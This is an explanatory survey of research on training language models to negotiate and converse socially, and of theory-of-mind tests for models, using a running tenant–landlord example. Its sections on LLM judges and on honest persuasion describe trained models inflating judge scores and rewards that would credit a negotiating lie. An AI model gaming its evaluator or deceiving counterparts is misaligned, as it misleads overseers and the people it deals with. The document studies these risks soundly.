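If raters knew the facts, were never swayed by flattery and could foresee how each conversation would go, factual sycophancy should largely disappear. The objective amplifies whichever kind of reply has the higher reward, which would now be the one that corrects the user. The same raters would prefer a useful question to a lucky guess. Sycophancy and guessing therefore come mainly from the data, and the objective makes them worse.

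Perfect raters would still choose the considerate reply, so training on their choices would not produce a realistic tenant. If the developer instead asked them which reply a tenant would be more likely to send, the data would improve, but training with a low β would still exaggerate the majority's choice. Simulation needs a different objective, such as the one used to train base models.

Even with perfect raters, training could produce a model that optimises for their approval rather than the tenant's interests, because either kind of model would score equally well.

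## Training on rated conversations between models

Comparing two replies can't measure how well a model negotiates, because that depends on how the whole conversation turns out. Suppose Mr Hale has texted Dana Reyes, the nurse from the role-play prompt, that her rent is going up from £900 to £1,020. She could answer "I can do £950" or ask "did the plumber ever bill you for that pipe in March?" A rater choosing the better next message would probably pick the offer, because it is about the rent. But if the question reminds Mr Hale that she cleared up after the burst pipe, he may accept a figure four messages later that he would have refused at the start.

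*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with comparing whole conversations. Training treats every message in a failed conversation as bad, even though most of them may have been fine. If the better conversation began from scratch, it may have gone better only because the other side behaved differently. Working out how much each message contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and recent training methods differ mainly in how they do it.

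### SOTOPIA

Researchers usually test these methods in SOTOPIA, a simulated setting that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Two language models play characters in one of 90 scenarios, which include negotiation, collaboration and competition. Each model sees the situation, its own character's background and goal, and part of the other character's profile, but not the other character's goal or secrets. On each turn, a model can speak, gesture, take a physical action or leave. Afterwards an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human rater, scores each character on seven dimensions.

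In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a scored example that they also showed to human raters. Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him, but Noah has other preferences. Donovan adapts his case to Noah's answers and offers to buy him a bubble tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan's secret is that he once released classified government information online.

| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score | Reason |
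|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | He responds naturally to what Noah says |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 | The compromise and the tea strengthen the friendship |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 | He learns almost nothing new |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | He doesn't hint at the leak |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | He breaks no moral rule or law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 | He pays for the tea |
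| Goal | 0 to 10 | 9 | Noah agrees to the comedy |

The overall score is the plain average, here 22/7, or 3.1. Because the ranges differ, even a perfect conversation would average only 5.7. Most comparisons therefore rely on the goal score.

### Scoring conversations and parts of them

The simplest approach is to score whole conversations and train the model on the good ones. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 100 new social tasks and ran ten conversations on each, with different pairs of characters. In the first stage, called behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters and judged the results. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the conversations with high goal scores. In the second stage, self-reinforcement, the fine-tuned model played both characters and trained on the top fifth of its own conversations for each task, so that the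 easy tasks didn't supply all the examples.

Every message in a selected conversation becomes an example, so the model learns to imitate the wasted messages as well as the decisive ones. Ma and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the part of the conversation that went wrong. They started from conversations in which their model scored below 7 for its goal. GPT-4o picked out a message that mattered to the goal and could have been better. Their model then wrote five new continuations from before that message, and the researchers kept the best one if it improved on the original. GPT-4o marked the part of the new version responsible for the improvement, and the researchers trained the model to prefer it to an equally long part of the original. If Dana gave away her £960 limit in her third message, the comparison would begin there and leave out the goodbyes.

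The training extends DPO by adding up the gap over several turns:

gap = Σₜ [β ln(new(Aₜ) / start(Aₜ)) − β ln(new(Bₜ) / start(Bₜ))]

Aₜ and Bₜ are the model's messages at turn t in the better and worse versions. In ordinary DPO, β ln Z cancels because both replies answer the same prompt, but here the two versions soon have different histories. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote the objective so that Z is the same constant at every turn, and it then cancels whenever both parts have the same number of turns. If one had five turns and the other three, two β ln Z terms would remain.

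### Dividing the credit between messages

Instead of comparing stretches of conversation, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, gave every message its own score. GPT-4o read the finished conversation and assigned each message a share of the credit between 0 and 1. In the basic version,

reward for a message = final score × its share

Suppose Dana finishes with a goal score of 9. If her greeting is given a share of 0.2 and her question about the plumber a share of 0.9, the greeting scores 1.8 and the question scores 8.1. The shares don't have to add up to one, so several messages can each be given most of the final score.

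How credit was divided among messages made a large difference on SOTOPIA's 14 hard tasks, which are difficult for both models and people. Before this training, the behaviour-cloned model scored 6.76 for achieving its goal. Giving every message the full final score reduced that to 5.61. Rewarding only the most important message gave 6.64, and forcing the shares of credit to add up to one gave 6.74. Leaving the shares unconstrained raised the score to 7.21.

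Yu and colleagues then combined the goal reward with rewards for relationship and knowledge, calculated in the same way and rescaled. This raised the goal score further, to 7.81, perhaps because friendly or curious messages keep a conversation going long enough to reach an agreement. When GPT-4o scored each message without seeing the later messages, the trained model reached only 6.69.

The hindsight scores are only available after a conversation ends, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict them from the conversation so far. The reward model could learn, for example, that reminding someone of a favour tends to help later. The language model then wrote several candidates for the next message, and reinforcement learning favoured those the reward model scored highly.

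Judging a message in hindsight takes into account only how one conversation happened to go. Dana's question might have been a good move even if the conversation went badly because Mr Hale was in a bad mood that day. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) proposed scoring messages by how the conversation could continue after them, and dividing the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Each message's credit is its average contribution over every order in which the messages could be added.

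Suppose Dana can expect a final score of 4 if she neither asks her question nor offers £950, 5 if she only asks the question, 6 if she only makes the offer, and 9 if she does both.

| Order | Credit for the question | Credit for the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then offer | 5 − 4 = 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Offer, then question | 9 − 6 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

The two averages add up to 5, the whole gain from 4 to 9. The question gets 2 points, although it adds only 1 by itself, because it also makes the offer more likely to succeed.

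To estimate each expected score, Feng and colleagues built a history with only the chosen messages and the replies to them. Two models continued the conversation from there, and a judge scored the endings. Ten messages have 1,024 subsets, so the researchers sampled at most 200 and ran two continuations from each. The shortened histories can be odd because a reply may refer to a message that is no longer there.

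In the paper's example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game, but Benjamin needs help with a speech. Her offer to stop in five minutes and then write him a detailed outline earns 1.5 of the 3 points gained, and her closing remark earns 0.3.

### Scoring while the conversation is under way

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, published in September, scored each message as it came and then added a score for the final outcome. They used six dimensions:

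- goal advancement
- strategic positioning
- relational attunement, or responding well to the other person
- persona consistency
- contextual coherence
- turn quality

For each dimension, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that point in the conversation, and the score is the fraction that the message meets. The weighting favours rapport and staying in character early on, favours the goal in the middle, and balances a clear conclusion against the relationship at the end.

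Training covers the whole conversation. A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward is still to come from any point. The credit for a message starts from

surprise = reward now + γ × predicted future reward after it − predicted future reward before it

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 before Dana asks about the plumber and 0.7 after Mr Hale's friendly reply. With γ at 1 and no immediate reward, her question gets a credit of 0.2 before anyone has mentioned a new figure. It also gets part of the credit for later surprises, and that part shrinks with each turn. Training in this way beat GRPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues had used, by 9.9 percentage points in goal achievement against GPT-5.5, even though both versions used the same rewards over several turns. GRPO has no value network and compares each result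 with the average of a group.

Also in September, *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added the amount of talk to the scoring. In its method, TACT, a larger model suggests two revisions of each message a small model writes. One says the same thing in fewer words, and the other may try a different approach. A simulated partner answers each version once.

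The small model then calculates how much more probable the text of its own goal has become, and the method picks the eligible revision with the largest increase per token. For example, an increase of 0.12 from a 20-token message ranks above 0.16 from a 40-token one. The larger model uses the chosen revision to score the small model's original message token by token.

TACT is an exception because it doesn't use a judge's score in training. But its measure has weaknesses too. If Dana's goal mentions £960, a refusal such as "I'm not taking £960" might also make the text of the goal more probable. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can favour a short commitment that leaves the agreement ambiguous.

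### How much the models improve

The table gives goal scores on all 90 scenarios, multiplied by ten so that the maximum is 100. The starting score for Sotopia-RL comes from Feng and colleagues.

| Method | Starting model | Conversation partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 76.2 |
| SDPO | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 77.0 | 81.3 |
| Sotopia-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 67.1 | 83.1 |
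| SAVOIR | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 67.1 | 84.2 |
| TACT | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | 43.3 | 56.1 |

Every method improved its starting model, but the methods can't be ranked from the table because they were tested with different partners and judges. Yu and colleagues' released model scored 83.1 with GPT-4o as both partner and judge, but 47.9 when Gong and colleagues tested it with a small partner model and DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge.

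SAVOIR's lead is also uncertain. On the hard tasks with GPT-4o as the partner, Feng and colleagues report 7.18 for SAVOIR and 6.68 for their own rerun of Sotopia-RL, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL. SAVOIR scored lower against stronger partners, with 6.64 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a further 17.8% drop against Gemini 3 Pro.

SocialRL has the broadest tests, with four starting models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, four partners and four sets of tasks. After converting every score to percentage points, Jianing Wang and colleagues found an average gain of 9.2 points in goal achievement. The gain was 10.7 points on tasks held out from the SOTOPIA-π collection, 9.6 on AgentSense (based on film and television scripts), 9.3 on SOTOPIA and 7.1 on SOTOPIA's hard tasks. Much of the improvement came from one weak model, Gemma-3-4B, which gained 21.8 points on each of the first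 two sets, while the other three models gained between 1.2 and 10.

GPT-5.5, without this training, still scored higher than the best trained model, with 69.0% against 59.6% on the held-out tasks and 91.7% against 87.2% on AgentSense. Feng and colleagues had argued that social intelligence differs from analytical reasoning, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 scored below SAVOIR. GPT-5.5's lead suggests that using a stronger general model can improve social performance more than giving a small model special training.

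The trained models may also take longer to reach an agreement. In Yu and colleagues' tests, training raised the average message from 37 words to 77 and the average conversation from 14 turns to 20. They count this as a sign of engagement, but someone negotiating with the model might find it tiresome. In Gong and colleagues' tests, Sotopia-RL used 1,104 tokens per conversation, SDPO 436 and TACT 281. TACT also had the highest goal score of the three, although its conversations had slightly more turns than those of its starting model.

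### When people do the judging

Language models assigned all of these goal scores. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues also had people rate 28 conversations per model on the hard tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the partner.

| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
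| After behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

When GPT-4 rated the conversations, the trained model scored 5.71, close to GPT-4's own 5.89. Human raters put the gap at almost a point, with 4.29 for the trained model and 5.25 for GPT-4. Training raised the model's score by 2.5 points in GPT-4's ratings but only 1.4 in the human ratings. GPT-4's ratings also became a less reliable guide to how well conversations had gone, as their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 for the starting model to 0.58 for the fully trained one.

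With only 28 conversations, these averages are imprecise, and the difference between 4.29 and 5.25 could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The judge's overestimate grew at each stage of training, which is more informative than that difference.

Choosing training data by the judge's ratings would cause the judge to overrate the trained model's conversations. If two conversations are equally good but the judge gives one a 9 and the other a 7, the one rated 9 goes into the training data. The model then learns whatever made the judge too generous, along with the real skill. A simple preference for GPT-4's style would not explain the results as well, because the judge overrated the trained model's conversations by more than twice as much as GPT-4's.

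In a later study by Yu and colleagues, four annotators from the research team rated goal completion on the hard tasks without knowing which method had produced each conversation.

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

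People and GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order, but people's scores differed less between methods. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the score GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and the score people gave by only 0.09. Part of this gap may come from different samples, because people rated 28 conversations per method, while GPT-4o's averages match its results for the full set of hard tasks.

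Yu and colleagues conclude that their model did not exploit the judge, because it also improved when four other language models did the judging and when it talked to different partners. This makes a quirk of GPT-4o an unlikely explanation. But language models may share a weakness, such as rating long, considerate messages too highly, and switching judges would not reveal it.

Feng and colleagues asked five experts to rate how strategic the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. SAVOIR averaged 4.06 and Sotopia-RL 3.41. The experts also found SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 16%. These results support the method's approach to individual messages, but they can't confirm the score of 7.18 because the experts did not rate whether the characters reached their goals.

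For SocialRL, human ratings of 100 conversations had a correlation of 0.93 with the automatic scores for goals and 0.95 with those for relationships. These high correlations suggest that the judge ranks conversations much as people do. They can't show whether its scores are too high, because adding 1.4 points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

Ma and colleagues chose the goal and relationship scores because GPT-4o's ratings of these are close to people's. The SOTOPIA-π results show that such agreement has to be checked again after training. For TACT, three LLM judges gave the same model the highest goal score, but Gong and colleagues say this does not establish that the judges agree with people.

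The safest check is to have people rate a sample of conversations from before and after training, mixed together. If the judge's ratings rise much more than people's ratings, the model has partly learned to raise the judge's ratings without improving its conversations to the same degree.

### Persuasion, honest or not

Apart from TACT, these methods optimise an LLM judge's rating, mainly of how well the conversation turned out. Suppose Dana falsely tells Mr Hale that she has found a cheaper flat nearby, and he settles for £950. If the final score is 9 and the lie's share is 0.9, the lie scores 8.1, the same as her question about the plumber. Sotopia-RL instructed GPT-4o to consider how critical a message was, "not the quality of the utterance itself".

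The lie could lower SOTOPIA's social-rules score, but Sotopia-RL's reward covers only goals, relationships and knowledge. The relationship score may not fall if Mr Hale never finds out. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can lead to a better result in a negotiation.

Training for a good outcome can worsen behaviour that the reward leaves out. On the full set of scenarios, SOTOPIA's score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61 with Sotopia-RL, on a scale where −10 means revealing critical secrets. The drop is small, and leaking a secret is not the same as manipulation.

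In one scene that Ruiyi Wang and colleagues examined closely, a character's goal was to injure someone. The starting model went ahead with the plan in every conversation where it stayed engaged. After behaviour cloning alone, it still did so every time and used about twice as many toxic words as the starting model. After both stages of training, it went ahead 44% of the time, the same as GPT-4. When playing the other character, it suggested more alternatives to violence than GPT-4 did. Each model had nine conversations in each role.

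Other results make widespread manipulation seem less likely. Ma and colleagues found that relationship scores rose with goal scores, and concluded that their model was not succeeding through threats or deception. Their argument is stronger for threats than for deception, because the other speaker notices a threat. In the human ratings for SOTOPIA-π, training improved the relationship score from −0.64 to 1.27 and the social-rules score from −1.57 to −0.46.

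The partner, GPT-3.5, also did better. People rated its success in reaching its own goal at 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model and 5.55 when it talked to the trained one. The trained model itself scored only 4.29, whereas GPT-4 scored 5.25 to its partner's 3.64, so the trained model may have been giving in too easily. Ma and colleagues noticed that behaviour cloning made their model easier to persuade, and Jianing Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise among SocialRL's remaining faults.

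On the hard tasks, TACT had a higher goal score than SDPO (4.37 compared with 3.54) but a lower relationship score (−0.49 compared with 0.34). Gong and colleagues warn that a measure based on one side's private goal can miss coercion and unreliable promises.

None of these scores directly measures deception. Yu and colleagues found that their model was no more toxic than before and did as well on questions about everyday morality, but a polite model can still mislead people. They list manipulation as a risk that current tests may miss.

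A tester could give one character a fact it would benefit from misstating, and count how often the character misstates it before and after training. The tester could then tell the partner the truth and ask whether it would still accept the deal. Mr Hale might stand by £950 after reconsidering the burst pipe, but he probably wouldn't after learning that the cheaper flat never existed.

Even an honest agreement doesn't show that the model worked out what the other side wanted, because a model that habitually offers compromises can also reach one. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues left explicit modelling of the other person's mind to future work, and two 2026 papers, ToMAgent and SocialRL, have since taken it up.

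## Testing whether a model infers intentions or matches patterns

Zhang and colleagues argue that role-play prompting and preference training mainly teach habits. A habit of offering compromises, for example, stops working when a landlord wants something unusual, such as a tenant who will stay for five years and never ring him at weekends. They write that these methods "largely optimize for surface-level statistical alignment" and treat social reasoning as a single prediction, whereas people interpret a remark, reflect on their interpretation and adapt it to the situation. They argue that models trained or prompted this way therefore miss unspoken intentions and generalise poorly to unfamiliar cultures and settings.

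### What the argument assumes

Its claim about the objective is mostly right, since neither training on text nor training on preferences measures whether the model understood anyone. The claim fits role-play prompting less well, because prompting involves no training.

The claim that people infer intentions is less certain. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) lists several accounts of how people attribute mental states. People may reason backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would explain it, as in inverse planning. They may imagine making the decision themselves, or link visible features directly to mental states. If the last account is right for some everyday remarks, people also respond to those remarks by matching patterns.

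"Single-step prediction" also describes many current models poorly. A model predicts one token at a time, but each prediction passes through many layers of computation, and reasoning models write out long reasoning before they reply. Preference training does not prevent the layered computation or the written reasoning.

The weakest step is inferring what a model has learned from its training objective. Suppose that in a training story, Dana leaves her spare key under the mat and goes to work, and Mr Hale moves it to the meter cupboard. The story continues, "That evening she finds herself locked out and looks under the", and the next word is "mat". A model that gives "mat" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5), and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Training favours any change that lowers the loss. Tracking what Dana has seen would do this, but so would a rule that characters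 look for things where they left them.

The two make different predictions if Mr Hale texts Dana to say that he has moved the key. A model that tracks her knowledge will now expect her to go to the cupboard, while the rule still predicts that she will go to the mat. If the training text contains enough stories like this one, as well as enough where the two predictions agree, tracking lowers the loss further than the rule does. If the predictions agree in nearly all the stories, the rule is good enough. The objective is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which of the two a model has learned.

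This objection shows only that the question needs evidence about models as well as a description of their training, not that models do infer intentions. Some evidence suggests that training on instructions helps. Hu and colleagues describe a study by van Duijn and colleagues (2023) in which instruction-tuned models outperformed children aged 7 to 10 on advanced tests, possibly because the training rewards cooperative communication.

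Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over whether models have a theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" one. It can mean giving the answers people give, or reaching those answers by the same computation. They compare the difference to multiplication, where a lookup table can give correct products without using people's method. They find that most studies in favour of theory of mind in models rely on the models' answers matching people's, while most studies against it use altered examples to argue that the computation differs.

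A model could also infer mental states reliably by a method unlike any that people use. That would be enough for someone who wants good advice or a good negotiator, so the useful tests are cases where a simple rule gives the wrong answer, as with the mazes.

### Changing a detail that should change the answer

Psychologists often test children with stories about false beliefs, such as ones where a container is mislabelled or someone moves an object while its owner is away. Kosinski (2023) gave such stories to language models and concluded that the best of them, a version of GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories.

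In the first original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag holds chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. The table shows how strongly it kept to these answers after each change.

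| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% |
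| Mark phones John about moving the cat, and John believes him | Box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% |

These answers fit rules such as "people believe the label" much better than they fit an inference about what Sam knows. But GPT-3.5 did not follow such a rule consistently. When the transparent-bag story ended with Sam delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating what is in it, the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported the opposite result, then traced the mistake to an extra space in the prompt.

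Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, calling it 99% successful at multiplication is misleading, because a general method would have worked on both.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out why models fail it. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. Such a model might reason well about Sam's beliefs if the story stated that she had recognised the popcorn.

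Ullman's results are now out of date. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found GPT-5 almost perfect on a false-belief task. It gave about a 100% chance that the character would look in the container where they believed the object was, and 0% for the one that held it. Human adults do worse because knowing the true location makes them overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 would therefore be good at predicting what the character will do but poor at simulating a person taking the test.

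Ullman warned that later models could train on published variations and pass them without acquiring a general ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about GPT-4, whose training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tests. Anyone using this method should write new stories and keep them offline.

### Naming a belief and using it

A model can correctly say what someone knows and then fail to use that knowledge when predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models generated the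 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid.

An updated version of the study covers 21 models, five of which appear below. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
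| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% show a consistent mistake. GPT-4o usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew what the reader knows. The wording might partly explain this, since buying mouldy food is a bad outcome regardless of who knows about the mould. However, people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

Reminding the models of their own answers about awareness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but only from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgement. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, and all three models in this experiment scored below 40% on judgement with that prompt.

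One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning shows how it went wrong. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o listed the snake among the relevant facts and reasoned that a neighbour who knew or suspected it was there would keep away. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew. A longer answer gave the model more room to reason but did not make it consider the neighbour's point of view.

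These results support part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. The models often failed to infer or use a mental state unless the question drew attention to it, as happens when a tenant hints. But the reminder's success is hard to explain if the models could only match surface patterns. They had at least some of the ability but did not apply it unprompted.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found a much smaller gap in GPT-5 when the task itself stated the beliefs. They gave models 600 tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, and asked them to bring about beliefs by moving people and objects. To make Olivia wrongly think a clock is in a cupboard, for instance, a model might put it there while she watches, send her out and then move it. Some goals involved beliefs about another person's beliefs.

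GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model of six to beat the human participants, who had first passed two simple screening tasks. Its success varied more across settings than theirs did. On goals involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at acting as at answering questions about similar stories, though it may still have a small gap between the two because Slater and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions.

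GPT-5's success here is compatible with its 40% on judgement in SimpleToM. The instructions in the acting task specify what each person should believe, whereas the model has to notice for itself that Mary's knowledge matters when it answers a question about her purchase. Newer models and reasoning models don't always do better in interaction. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, which builds tests into a board game, found that reasoning models did significantly worse on those tests than older models.

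### The same problem in another guise

Someone who understands how beliefs and desires lead to action can apply that understanding to choices about fruit, films or rent. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built two small worlds with identical logic to test whether GPT-4o could do the same.

In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has a belief about whether each container holds apples, oranges or both, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Since walking takes effort, he should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested every combination of nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of likes and nine pairs of actual contents, for a total of 243 prompts. The actual contents should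 not affect the prediction, because Jason can't see them.

GPT-4o's predictions matched a full rule that took account of beliefs, desires and effort better than they matched simpler rules that left some of these out. Jason should choose the box in 85% of cases, so a model could score well by always saying "box", but GPT-4o's answers matched the full rule better than they matched a rule of always saying "box".

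MovieWorld replaces the containers with two screenings at a foreign film festival, and walking with waiting. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is action, romance or both. Every ContainerWorld problem has an exact counterpart in MovieWorld, so a model with a single general understanding should give closely matching answers in both.

GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48. The researchers also reversed the task, giving the model an action and asking it to infer the mental states behind it. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78, but those about desires hardly did, at 0.18. When it had to infer both at once, the correlation was 0.39.

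They then checked whether the model's predictions of actions agreed with its inferences about preferences within a single world. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. The model gives a 90% chance that he will cross the room if he dislikes apples, 8% if he likes both fruits and 2% if he dislikes oranges. If these three preferences were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that he dislikes apples once he has crossed the room. If the model instead infers that he probably likes both, its inference contradicts its predictions.

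GPT-4o failed this check in both worlds. It also fell short on a more lenient check, in which the researchers took the mental state it had inferred and asked whether it would predict from that state the action it had just explained. A model with unusual ideas about people could pass both checks as long as it used the same ideas to infer mental states and to predict actions. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against a single underlying theory than a wrong answer would be.

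Muchovej and colleagues published the study in February 2026 but ran it in November 2024, on a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. They tested no other model, though they expected others to do similarly. The low correlation between the worlds may also overstate the problem, because a sensible observer might weigh waiting 85 extra minutes for a film differently from walking 50 steps. They don't report a correlation for people's predictions, which would show how large this effect is.

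### When a simple rule passes the test

A high score, even on a large set of questions, is weak evidence that a model infers intentions if it could have answered them by matching patterns. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) became suspicious when a model they had trained did better on harder questions than on easier ones. They then checked eight popular theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts.

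Researchers showed a language model a varied sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose simple rules that might predict the answers. They wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. They repeated the search three times.

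They also measured whether the wording gave answers away. For a feature such as the length of an answer option or the words it shares with the story, they calculated

score = I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct, and I(Z; Y) is how much knowing the feature reduces that uncertainty. The score ranges from 0, when the feature removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. A dataset was flagged if its average score across the features was 0.15 or more.

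Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the outermost person left | 95% overall, 99% on the two hardest levels |
| ExploreToM | Name the only room mentioned or, for containers, the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if their name is in a short extract; reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" information | 86% of the questions these rules cover |
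| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the final container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |

Hi-ToM includes questions about beliefs nested up to four deep. In "Where does Dana think the plumber thinks the key is?", Dana is the outermost person. Suppose the key is under the mat and everyone is present. Dana leaves, and then Mr Hale moves the key to the cupboard. The rule correctly gives "under the mat". Now suppose instead that the plumber leaves first, Mr Hale moves the key while Dana watches, and then Dana leaves. Dana knows that the plumber missed the move, so the right answer is still the mat, but the rule gives the cupboard. Since the rule scores 99% on the hardest questions, very few of them can involve a case like this.

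The evidence against ToMi is weaker. For a question about the apple's actual location, such as "Where is the apple really?", naming the last container is a correct method rather than a shortcut. That rule's high score shows that many of ToMi's questions don't test beliefs, but the belief questions could still be sound.

Zhong and colleagues found no such shortcuts in OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. They concluded that belief questions are easier to answer with shortcuts than intention questions, because the answer to a belief question may depend only on who was present when something moved.

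A dataset without simple shortcuts can still test something other than theory of mind. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each story into a formal list of events, then used an ordinary program to work out the state of the world after each event. With this record, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMA-ToM. People scored 82.5% on MMToM and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM.

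Yi and colleagues infer that models mostly fail these tests because they lose track of events. That is probably part of the explanation, but their program also recorded which objects each person had seen and which remarks each person had heard. Working that out is a large part of reasoning about beliefs, so the program did some of the reasoning that the tests were meant to measure. In a sample of 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong, 27 errors came from mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations, and 13 from a faulty record.

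### What models learn from flawed and sound data

Shortcuts matter most when developers train on the data. Zhong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, a small open model, in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to give the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning with reasoning, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and received one point for a correct answer and one for following the required format. In reinforcement learning without reasoning, it answered immediately and received a point if it was correct. A program checked the answers, so the rewards did not depend on raters' preferences.

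The table shows accuracy for the model with 7 billion parameters, before and after training, on questions from the training dataset and from others.

| Training data | Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM, with shortcuts | No training | 62.0% | Hi-ToM 43.6% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | Hi-ToM 34.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | Hi-ToM 34.0% |
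| | Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | Hi-ToM 35.3% |
| OpenToM, no shortcuts found | No training | 46.4% | ToMATO 67.5%, ExploreToM 62.0% |
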